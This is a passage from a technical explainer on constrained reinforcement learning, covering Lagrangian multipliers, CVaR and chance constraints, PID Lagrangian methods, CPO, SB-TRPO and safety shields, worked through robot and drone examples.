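In the example, the best return is $4 + 66.7\,(d - 0.01)$ for limits $d$ between 0.01 and 0.10. The slope of this line, 66.7, is the multiplier, so raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would add about 0.67 to the return.

Slater's condition requires some policy that meets the limit with room to spare. Route A does so by a margin of 0.04. The margin matters because it caps the multiplier. Suppose a policy $\pi_0$ stays below the limit by a margin $m$, and let $J^*$ be the best permitted return. At the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, the score of $\pi_0$ is $J_R(\pi_0) + \lambda^* m$. With a zero gap, no score exceeds $J^*$, so

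$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J^* - J_R(\pi_0)}{m}.$$

For route A the cap is $(6.67 - 4)/0.04 \approx 66.7$, which is exactly the optimal multiplier. With a smaller margin, the multiplier may have to be larger. At a limit of exactly 0.01 there is no margin, so the only permitted policy is always taking A, which is also the lexicographic choice. Every multiplier from 66.7 upwards then solves the dual problem. The duality gap is still zero, as it is for any linear programme with finitely many variables when some policy meets the limit.

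### Why the multiplier does not determine the policy

The optimal multiplier of 66.7 is also the penalty at which A and C tie. A program given only the multiplier might therefore return "always C", which has twice the permitted accident probability, or "always A", which earns 4. The program also needs the limit to find the optimal policy. When the optimal multiplier is positive, an optimal policy uses up the limit exactly, and only the mixture with $4/9$ on C does that.

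*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that such ties are widespread. For any given multiplier, some deterministic policy has the highest score. If only a randomised policy solves the CMDP, it must therefore tie with a deterministic policy that does not solve it.

In one example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves at random solves the task. The agent can instead be given a reward of 1 at the base and a multiplier as the reward for each region. If both multipliers are below 1, it spends as much time as it can at the base. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, it stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, including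 the worst. A training method that adjusts the multipliers can therefore keep switching between policies that each fail the requirements, although their average over time meets them.

### What changes when the policy is a neural network

The zero-gap theorem assumes that every possible policy is available, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues consider networks that can approximate any policy to within $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest total difference in action probabilities in any state. They prove that the dual solution falls short of the optimum by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$. This shortfall also grows with the size of the rewards and the multipliers.

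They give the remaining factor as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their lemma supports this only for a return rescaled to an average per step. The factor for the discounted total should be $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, because small errors in the policy accumulate. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it makes an irreversible mistake, and its network cannot reduce the probability of that mistake below 0.005 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return falls from 100 to about 67.

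Many networks in use are not good approximators in this sense. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that these networks typically output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. If the best policy steers left half the time and right half the time, a single bell curve centred between the two puts most of its probability on driving straight ahead. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. The gap grew as they made the agent treat larger groups of neighbouring positions alike, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

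### What a limit on average cost permits

Even an exact solution keeps only the average within the limit. The robot's optimal policy takes a route with twice the permitted accident probability in four runs out of nine and offsets this with a safer route in the others. Rare, severe damage averages out in the same way. If one run in 1,000 causes damage of 50 and the other 999 cause none, the average damage is 0.05. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe a small CMDP with a limit of 0.5 whose optimal policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, although one of them can lead to a run that exceeds the limit.

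Discounting weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, an accident at step 500 adds only $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$ to the cost, so a policy that is certain to crash at that step would satisfy a limit of 0.01. The limit can therefore be safely read as a maximum accident probability only when costs are undiscounted or runs are very short.

### Stricter constraints

Stricter formulations restrict the total cost of a run, $C = \sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)$, rather than only its average:

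| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | the average run stays within $d$ |
| Chance constraint | $\Pr(C > d) \le \delta$ | at most a share $\delta$ of runs exceeds $d$ |
| Conditional value at risk | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ | the worst share $\alpha$ of runs averages at most $d$ |
| Almost-sure budget | $\Pr(C \le d) = 1$ | every run stays within $d$ |
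| Constraint in every state | $h(s_t) \le 0$ for all $t$, from every possible start | no run ever enters an unsafe state |

In the last row, $h$ is a function that is positive in unsafe states only. Conditional value at risk has the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_u \Big\{ u + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-u,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The best $u$ is the threshold that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs from the rest, and the second term adds the average excess over that threshold.

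The two policies compared earlier show how much the measures' results can differ. One policy takes one unsafe step in 10 per cent of runs, and the other takes ten unsafe steps in 1 per cent of runs.

| Measure, without discounting | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected unsafe steps | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of an unsafe run | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average of the worst 5 per cent of runs | 1 | 2 |
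| Most unsafe steps in any run | 1 | 10 |

The first policy is preferable under conditional value at risk and an almost-sure budget, but not under a chance constraint on unsafe runs. Designers therefore need different constraints depending on whether they care about how often accidents happen or how bad they get.

Some of the constraints imply others. Conditional value at risk equals the expected cost when $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the cost of the worst run as $\alpha$ shrinks. An almost-sure budget of $d$ therefore implies $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$, which in turn implies an expected cost of at most $d$. The CVaR bound also implies that at most a share $\alpha$ of runs exceeds $d$. A chance constraint alone does not limit expected cost, because the runs that exceed $d$ may do so by any amount.

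Conversely, a limit on expected cost implies a weak chance constraint when costs cannot be negative. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the total cost $C$ is at least $b$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[C]/b$. If a policy averages 0.1 unsafe steps per run, at most 1 per cent of its runs can have ten or more, and the second policy reaches that bound exactly.

Chance constraints and conditional value at risk generally cannot be expressed in the linear programme, because the occupancy measure does not determine how cost is spread over runs. In the staying example with a cost of 1 per visit, the agent that tosses one coin before the run has a total cost of 10 in half its runs and 1 in the rest. The agent that stays with probability 0.91 at each step has the same occupancy measure, but its total is always below 10. The worst half of the runs therefore averages 10 for the first agent and less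 for the second.

An agent can satisfy constraints on whole runs by keeping track of what it has spent. Wachi and colleagues define the remaining budget $\eta_t$, which starts at $d$ and changes by

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

The division by $\gamma$ reflects that later costs count for less. A run stays within its total budget exactly when no single cost exceeds the budget remaining at that step. Including $\eta_t$ in the state therefore turns an almost-sure budget into a constraint on each step. Wachi and colleagues apply the same conversion to expected cost, but the limit at each step then depends on the policy's average cost so far, so a designer cannot set it in advance.

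Strict budgets also remove the need for randomisation. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies budgets that must hold at every moment of every run, which for non-negative undiscounted costs is the same as an almost-sure budget. For every randomised policy that satisfies such a budget, some deterministic policy also satisfies it and earns at least as much reward. Randomising does not help because low-cost runs cannot offset runs that exceed the budget.

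Finding the best policy is harder, however. The paper proves that the problem is NP-complete even with one state and two actions, because it contains the knapsack problem. At each step the agent either takes an item, which has a value and a weight, or leaves it. No efficient exact method is known for NP-complete problems in general. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives an efficient approximation for expected, chance and almost-sure constraints, but the resulting policy may exceed the limits by a small chosen amount.

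Constraints in every state also make safety independent of the starting distribution, since a policy that is safe from each starting state is safe for any distribution over them. If the accident probability may not exceed 0.05 from either depot, the robot must use the $5/9$ and $4/9$ mixture at the first depot. Its average reward over both depots falls from 7.50 to 5.83, but closing the second depot no longer causes it to exceed the limit.

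A still stricter rule limits the accident probability of the route the robot actually takes, rather than the average over the coin toss. This excludes C altogether, so B becomes the best choice.

With continuous states, such rules amount to infinitely many constraints. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first combine all future steps from each starting state into one number, such as the discounted count of unsafe steps, which is zero only if the agent never enters an unsafe state. Each starting state then needs its own multiplier, which a neural network computes from the state. They argue that a single multiplier would penalise all states equally, making the agent too cautious where there is little danger and still unsafe where there is a lot.

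## Algorithms for constrained problems and what they guarantee

The linear programme needs the transition probabilities and one variable for every combination of state and action. A robot that learns from sensor readings does not know the probabilities and cannot list every combination, so designers train a neural network on sampled runs instead. The main algorithms either adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training or restrict how each update may change the policy.

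### The Lagrangian loop

The most common method repeats three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy $\pi_k$ several times and averages the total costs to estimate $J_C(\pi_k)$.
2. The training program raises the multiplier if the estimate exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\;\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\}.$$

3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with $r - \lambda_{k+1} c$ as the reward.

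The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly the multiplier reacts. The estimate in step 1 is noisy. If the true accident probability is 0.05, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.022, so the multiplier moves up and down even when the policy is exactly at the limit.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) add two practical details. They estimate future reward and future cost separately, because a single estimate of $r - \lambda c$ would become outdated whenever the multiplier changed. They also divide the policy's update by $1+\lambda$, so that a large multiplier does not change the policy drastically.

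In the three-route example, suppose the limit is 0.05, the step size is 100, and the robot finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round. The multiplier starts at 0. The robot takes C, which exceeds the limit by 0.05, so the multiplier grows by 5 per round. After 14 rounds it reaches 70, which is above the critical value of 66.7, and the robot switches to A. Route A is 0.04 below the limit, so the multiplier falls to 66 and the robot returns to C. From round 14 on, the multiplier cycles through nine values: 70, 66, 71, 67, 63, 68, 64, 69, 65.

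The robot takes A in five rounds of each cycle and C in four. Its average accident probability over a cycle is exactly 0.05 and its average reward is 6.67, the same as for the optimal mixture. But in every round its policy is either "always C" or "always A", never the mixture.

The scale of the rewards matters too. If all rewards were ten times larger, the critical multiplier would be 667, and at the same step size the robot would take C for 134 rounds before its first switch. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost part of each update to the same size as the reward part. In one simulated navigation task, learning was then almost identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

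### Why the loop oscillates

A neural network changes gradually, so the agent's behavior lags behind changes in the multiplier. The multiplier rises for as long as cost is above the limit and peaks just as cost falls back to it, so the pressure to reduce cost is strongest when no further reduction is necessary. Cost then drops well below the limit, and the multiplier falls. Eventually it is low enough for the agent to pursue reward again, but it keeps falling until cost passes the limit once more. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained a simulated four-legged robot, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Engineers know the pattern from integral control, which sets a control signal according to the accumulated past error.

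The three-route example shows the mechanism exactly. Let the robot take C with probability $q$ and A otherwise, and let $q$ and $\lambda$ change continuously in the directions that the loop prescribes:

$$\dot q = 6 - 0.09\lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha\,(0.09q - 0.04).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the multiplier's learning rate and a dot means the rate of change. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

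$$\ddot q = -0.0081\,\alpha\,\big(q - \tfrac{4}{9}\big).$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. As long as $q$ stays between 0 and 1, it oscillates around the optimal value of $4/9$ forever. In general, curvature in the return and the cost provides the friction, and the loop settles if that curvature damps movement in every direction. Here both are linear in $q$, so there is no friction.

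When Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate, the oscillations in cost became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared. However, the multiplier then jumped between extremes, and the agent earned less reward.

### PID control of the multiplier

Engineers usually stabilise integral control by adding two terms, one proportional to the current error and one that depends on how fast the error is changing. The result is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Stooke and colleagues apply it to the multiplier:

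$$\lambda = \max\{0,\;\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\}.$$

$\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the accumulated excess, and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last round, or zero if cost fell. The designer chooses the three coefficients, and setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the standard loop.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the accumulated excess is 200, $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_P = 0.1$. The integral term contributes 2 whether the current cost is 35 or 15. Adding the proportional term makes the multiplier 3 at a cost of 35 and 1 at a cost of 15, so the penalty weakens as soon as cost falls below the limit. The derivative term raises the multiplier when cost is rising, even if it is still within the limit. With $K_D = 0.1$, a rise from 15 to 20 adds 0.5.

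In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength $\beta$ adds $-0.0081\,\beta\,\dot q$ to the right-hand side. This acts as friction, so $q$ itself settles at $4/9$ and the final policy meets the limit.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals among hazards. The standard loop overshot or oscillated in most environments. In the four where they compared a wide range of learning rates, proportional control reduced the total violation during training for all but the highest rates. They leave a rigorous analysis for future work, so only experiments and the friction argument support the method.

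Another remedy adds a squared term to the Lagrangian, which has a similar damping effect. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use it in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* to train policies that can represent several distinct good actions in a state. They attribute the instability partly to inaccurate cost estimates early in training, which push both the policy and the multiplier in wrong directions. The squared term makes the objective more bowl-shaped near the cost limit, and therefore easier to optimise.

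Their theorem also states that the squared term leaves the optimal distribution of actions unchanged. This does not follow from their formula in general, because when the multiplier is positive, the added term is zero only for actions whose expected cost equals the limit.

### Guarantees for the average and for the last policy

The loop's update rule gives a simple guarantee about the average. Each round raises the multiplier by at least $\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)$, so adding up $N$ rounds gives

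$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_N - \lambda_0}{\eta N}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. In the three-route example the multiplier never exceeds 71, so the average excess is at most 0.0071 after 100 rounds and 0.00071 after 1,000. If no policy meets the limit, the multiplier grows without bound, so the argument no longer applies.

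This bound does not apply to the last policy, which may be "always C" no matter how many rounds have run. A designer can still use the average by storing every policy and drawing one at random before each run. The expected cost of this mixture is the average of the stored policies' costs. Averaging the parameters of the stored networks generally does not work, because cost is not a linear function of the parameters.

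The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues has the same limitation. They prove that the loop brings the dual value $g(\lambda)$ close to the best permitted return if training nearly maximises the Lagrangian in every round. At a multiplier of 70, the dual value in the example is 6.8, close to the optimum of 6.67, but the robot's policy is "always A", which earns 4.

Some theorems do cover the final policy. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes one for an early method whose multiplier changes much more slowly than its policy. The method converges to a locally optimal policy within the limit if, among other conditions, every local optimum is within the limit. A designer can hardly check that condition for a neural network. A slow multiplier also means that the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect, as Stooke and colleagues point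 out.

### Zero violation by tightening the limit

The early rounds of the loop exceed the limit, so the average excess approaches zero from above. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) removes the remaining excess by training against a stricter limit, $d - \kappa$.

With $\kappa = 0.01$ in the three-route example, the robot trains against a limit of 0.04. The multiplier now rises by 6 when the robot takes C and falls by 3 when it takes A, and it never exceeds 72. After at most 72 rounds, the average accident probability over all rounds, including the early ones, is at or below the original limit of 0.05. The tighter limit lowers the long-run average reward from 6.67 to 6. "Zero violation" still refers to the average, and the robot follows the policy "always C" in every third round.

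Bai and colleagues prove such a result for policies with general parameters, under these assumptions:

- Slater's condition holds with a known margin, which the algorithm uses to cap the multiplier.
- Small changes in the parameters change the logarithms of the action probabilities smoothly.
- Every change in the parameters alters the policy noticeably. Neural networks often violate this, because changes in different layers can cancel out.
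- The network can approximate the policies that the proof needs, and a standard approximation of the advantages of actions has a bounded error.

The last two points matter most in practice. If the network is not expressive enough, $\kappa$ must include an allowance for the approximation error, and the guarantee on reward weakens by a similar amount.

The theorem also states how much data the method needs. To bring the average return within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, apart from approximation error, the number of samples grows as

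$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^8\,\epsilon^4}.$$

Two earlier methods for general policies needed a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^6$ and still allowed a small violation. Bai and colleagues cite a lower bound proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ for algorithms with zero violation. Under their theorem, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of samples required by 10,000. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the $(1-\gamma)^{-8}$ term alone is $10^{16}$. Such formulas are useful for comparing methods but not for planning a training run.

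The experiment was small, with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.8. After 7,000 updates, the version with the original limit still had some violation, while the version with $\kappa = 0.5$ had none and earned reward at a similar rate.

Learning on a real machine requires each policy to be acceptable, so an average guarantee is not enough. The theorem of Mestres and colleagues, described earlier, bounds the excess after every update.

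### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced a method (CPO) that also tries to keep every policy near the limit. The difficulty is that the agent cannot know the cost of a new policy without running it. CPO predicts the cost from runs of the current policy:

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big].$$

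The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is how much more cost the agent should expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ than if it follows its current policy there. A prediction of a new policy's cost, called a surrogate, uses the average of this advantage over the new policy's actions in the states that the current policy visits. The surrogate is accurate only if the two policies visit similar states.

CPO therefore looks for the new policy within a trust region, a set of policies close to the current one. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ, and allows an average divergence of at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, an agent that chooses each of two actions with probability 0.50 can raise one of those probabilities to about 0.57 in a single update.

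Each update has the following steps:

1. The agent runs the current policy and estimates how changes in the parameters affect return, cost and divergence.
2. If some policy in the trust region has a predicted cost within the limit, CPO moves towards the one with the highest predicted return.
3. Otherwise it takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows and ignores reward.
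4. It shortens the step until the sampled estimates confirm that the new policy meets the conditions.

CPO also uses a multiplier to solve step 2, but calculates it from scratch at each update. Errors from past updates therefore don't accumulate, which removes the main cause of the oscillations described above.

In the three-route example, the robot makes only one choice, so its policy doesn't affect which states it visits, and the surrogate is exact. Starting from a random policy within the limit, CPO with exact calculations would keep every policy at or below 0.05 and approach the mixture with $4/9$ on C.

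Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with the Lagrangian loop on simulated robots that earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. With the simplest robot, CPO followed the limit almost exactly. With a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian loop stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, after about 350 updates, and then cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could substantially reduce the return.

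They also tested fixed penalties on the four-legged robot. With a coefficient of 1, the agent incurred very high costs, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn reward. This is direct evidence that penalties can be hard to tune in reinforcement learning. CPO's advantage over adjustable multipliers is less clear, since Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods performed as well as CPO or better in a later comparison.

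### How loose the worst-case bound is

Achiam and colleagues prove that a CPO update from step 2 cannot exceed the limit by more than a certain amount:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The experiments used $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, so the excess could be as large as about $5{,}629\,\epsilon_C$.

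For a cost of at most 1 per step, the table compares this excess with the highest cost any policy could incur. It assumes $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, meaning that in the most affected state the new policy's actions change expected future cost by a tenth of one unsafe step.

| Discount factor | Highest possible cost, $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Excess allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 140 |
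| 0.995 | 200 | 563 |

In the last two rows, the bound permits more cost than is possible, so it rules out nothing. To guarantee an excess of at most 1 at a discount factor of 0.995, the trust region would have to shrink from 0.01 to about 0.00000003, which would make learning extremely slow.

Much of the looseness comes from the step in the proof that bounds how far the new policy can shift the distribution of visited states. At these settings the bound is 28, but two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure. Replacing 28 with 2 reduces the excess from $5{,}629\,\epsilon_C$ to $400\,\epsilon_C$. For $\epsilon_C = 0.1$ this is 40, still four times the limit of 10 for the four-legged robot in the circle task.

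The bound also assumes that the agent knows the expected costs and advantages exactly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to another type of constraint and notes that the new bound, like the original, loosens as the discount factor approaches 1 and omits estimation error. Achiam and colleagues compensate by adding a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned prediction of whether the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. This brought the true cost closer to the limit in most of their tests.

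### When CPO gets stuck, and SB-TRPO

Some requirements permit no accidents, which corresponds to a cost limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues show that CPO can then settle on a safe policy that earns less reward than the best safe policy. Their example has two states. In the first, the agent can either move to the second state, where it earns a reward, or avoid that state. In the second, one action is safe and the other incurs a cost. The best policy enters the second state and acts safely there, earning the full reward at no cost.

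Suppose the agent starts by choosing at random in both states. Its expected cost is proportional to the probability of entering the second state times the probability of the unsafe action there. The agent can reduce this cost by entering the second state less often or by acting more safely there. CPO's recovery step minimises cost alone, so it does both.

The probability of the unsafe action never reaches zero, because the KL divergence would then be infinite. Entering more often therefore always adds cost, and CPO never raises the probability of entering. The agent earns at most half of the available reward, however long it trains.

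Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) avoids this by asking for less. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region around $\pi_k$. The next policy is the one in that region with the highest return that satisfies

$$J_C(\pi) \;\le\; J_C(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big).$$

The parameter $\beta$, called the safety bias, is the fraction of the possible cost reduction that each update must achieve. If the current cost is 0.25 and the lowest cost within the trust region is 0.21, a safety bias of 0.75 requires a cost of at most 0.22. Some policy always satisfies this condition, so the method needs no separate recovery step. With $\beta = 1$ and a cost limit of zero, it is equivalent to CPO.

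If the trust region is small and the discount factor is close to 1, the agent in the two-state example can initially get about 82 per cent of the largest possible reduction just by acting more safely in the second state. A safety bias of 0.75, which Wagner and colleagues use, therefore allows the agent to enter the second state more often.

They prove that in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the cost converges to the lowest cost any policy can achieve. If $\beta$ is below 1, the return also converges to the highest return among the policies with that cost. The proof mixes the current policy with the best of these minimum-cost policies. The mixture stays inside the trust region if the minimum-cost policy's share is small enough, and because $\beta$ is below 1, the mixture eventually achieves the required cost reduction. An agent therefore cannot get stuck at a lower return, because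 a better update would always be available.

The minimum-cost policy with the highest reward solves the lexicographic problem, not a CMDP with a positive limit. In the three-route example, SB-TRPO converges to always taking A, with a reward of 4, even if the designer would accept an accident probability of 0.05. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not directly support positive limits.

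For neural networks, the method replaces the ideal update with a mixture of two steps, one that improves reward as fast as possible and one that reduces cost as fast as possible. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 1 unit and the cost step would lower it by 2. A safety bias of 0.75 requires a reduction of 1.5, so the update is one sixth reward step and five sixths cost step.

A second theorem states that a short enough step in this direction lowers cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero. The same step does not lower reward if the cost step and the reward gradient are at most 90 degrees apart. In a simulated driving task, most CPO updates were at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, while most SB-TRPO updates were at 60 to 70 degrees from it.

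### Which guarantees survive neural networks and sampling error

| Method | Guarantee | With a neural network | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian loop | dual value close to the best permitted return | holds approximately if the network can represent nearly every policy and training nearly maximises the Lagrangian | not covered |
| PID control | no general theorem | – | – |
| Tightened limit | average cost of all policies within the original limit | holds under the assumptions on smoothness, parameters and approximation error | covered |
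| CPO | excess of each new policy below a loose bound | holds if the program solves each update exactly | not covered |
| SB-TRPO, ideal update | lowest cost, then highest return | not covered | not covered |
| SB-TRPO, practical update | lower cost after a short enough step | holds for differentiable policies | not covered |

No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks that Wagner and colleagues simulated. They attribute this partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients.

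A designer therefore still has to test the final policy. About 1,800 independent runs are needed to estimate an accident probability near 0.05 to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. The estimate applies only to the conditions of the test, but it requires no assumptions about the network or the training algorithm.

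## Shields that rule out every unsafe action

The guarantees for constrained training depend on the network and on how well the training went. A shield checks each action separately, so its guarantee holds even for an untrained policy that acts at random. But someone first has to model the environment and work out which actions are safe.

### From a safety rule to a set of allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues start from a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at every step or at the next one. Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

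A safety automaton can monitor such a rule. It has a finite number of internal states and moves between them as it reads one observation and one action per step. For the tank, these states record whether the valve is open and how recently it changed. The automaton enters an error state as soon as a step breaks the rule. This works for any rule whose violations show up after finitely many steps. An automaton can therefore monitor "the drone arrives within 30 minutes" but not "the drone eventually arrives", because no finite delay proves that the drone will never arrive.

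The shield also needs a model that lists the possible next states for each state and action. For the tank, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The model contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater, which is irrelevant to the rule.

The automaton and the model together define a game, which has 602 states for the tank. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment, treated as an opponent, picks any outcome that the model allows. The agent wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. To find the states from which it can win, one starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that are not unsafe and repeatedly removes those that offer no secure action:

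$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action } a \text{ has } T(s,a) \subseteq W_i \,\}.$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the set of possible next states. The process stops at a set $W$, the winning region, which is the safe set of the game. The allowed actions in a state $s$ of $W$ are those that cannot lead out of it:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a : T(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the game, but the game can be very large.

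The tank's shield enforces two limits that don't appear in the rule. It never lets the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and with an inflow of 2 litres per second and no outflow, the level would rise by 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

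### A drone in gusty wind

Suppose a drone flies north across a small grid, one row per step, and cannot stop. At each step it can turn left, which also takes it one column west, or fly straight, in which case a gust may push it one column east. A building fills columns 3 to 5 of row 4, and leaving the grid sideways counts as a crash. The run ends in row 4. The table shows the allowed actions in each cell.

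| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | free | free | building | building | building |
| Row 3 | straight | left | left | none | none |
| Row 2 | straight | either | left | left | none |
| Row 1 | straight | either | either | left | left |

The first pass removes columns 4 and 5 of row 3, because both actions lead into the building from there. The second pass removes column 5 of row 2, where a left turn leads to one of the cells just removed. The third pass removes nothing, so the calculation ends.

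In row 1, column 4, flying straight causes no immediate crash, but a gust would push the drone to row 2, column 5, where every sequence of actions ends in a crash. The shield therefore allows only the left turn, no matter how rare gusts are, because the game contains no probabilities.

In this example, the drone's cell determines what can happen next. A car one metre from a wall, by contrast, is safe when parked but not at high speed. If the model records only positions, the shield has to store earlier ones. Speed is the difference between two successive positions, acceleration between two successive speeds, and jerk between two successive accelerations. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, prove that the shield needs to store one state for a speed limit, two for a limit on acceleration and three for a limit on jerk. With 100 positions, that means 100,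 10,000 and 1,000,000 possible histories. Their algorithm saves work by solving the problem for the speed limit first and discarding every history that breaks it.

### Menus and corrections

A designer can attach the same shield to an agent in two ways. A menu shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses. A correcting shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is not on the list. In row 1, column 4, the menu shield offers only "left", and the correcting shield changes "straight" to "left".

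A menu requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. A correcting shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy already trained without one, but the designer has to choose how it replaces unsafe actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) suggests a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the allowed action with the highest estimated return. The paper also provides software that connects shields to standard training code, so the main effort left is modelling the environment.

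When a shield replaces an unsafe action, it complicates learning because the reward comes from an action that the agent did not propose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the rejected action or crediting it with the reward that its replacement earned. With crediting, the agent loses nothing by proposing unsafe actions and may do so forever. Penalties discourage such proposals but do not guarantee that they disappear. With either method, the shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

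### Two guarantees and their assumptions

An agent that starts in the winning region never reaches an unsafe state and never runs out of allowed actions. Every allowed action keeps the agent in the region whatever the environment does, and every state in the region has at least one allowed action. This holds for any policy, so it also holds during training.

The other guarantee is maximal permissiveness, which means that the shield blocks an action only if some outcome in the model would let the environment force a violation later. For any blocked action, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits the model and in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. Any shield that allowed the action would fail in that environment. They write out the proof only for menu shields, but *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) covers both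 kinds.

A shield that is maximally permissive for its model can still rule out behaviour that is safe in reality. Suppose the designer is unsure about the wind and models gusts of up to two columns. Recalculating the table leaves only columns 4 and 5 of row 1 in the winning region, with a left turn as the only allowed action. Columns 1 to 3 are excluded because a drone that keeps turning left runs out of room and must then fly straight, and a strong gust could push it into the building. If real gusts never exceed one column, the shield has excluded three safe starting cells.

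A shield can allow accidents if its model is too optimistic. For example, if the model assumes that left turns always work but they sometimes fail, a drone in row 3, column 3 can crash while following the shield exactly. The construction of Alshiekh and colleagues also treats any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, so the shield allows every action from that point on.

The rule must also describe the real danger, and the sensors must measure the state correctly. A shield can keep a drone out of cells marked as buildings, but it cannot keep the drone away from a building that the vision system fails to detect.

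Finally, the run must start in the winning region. The robot in the three-route example starts outside it, because it has to take a route and every route can cause an accident. A strict shield would block all three routes because it treats an accident probability of 0.01 the same as one of 0.10, so a shield has to use probabilities to distinguish the routes.

### Why a perfect filter costs no long-run reward

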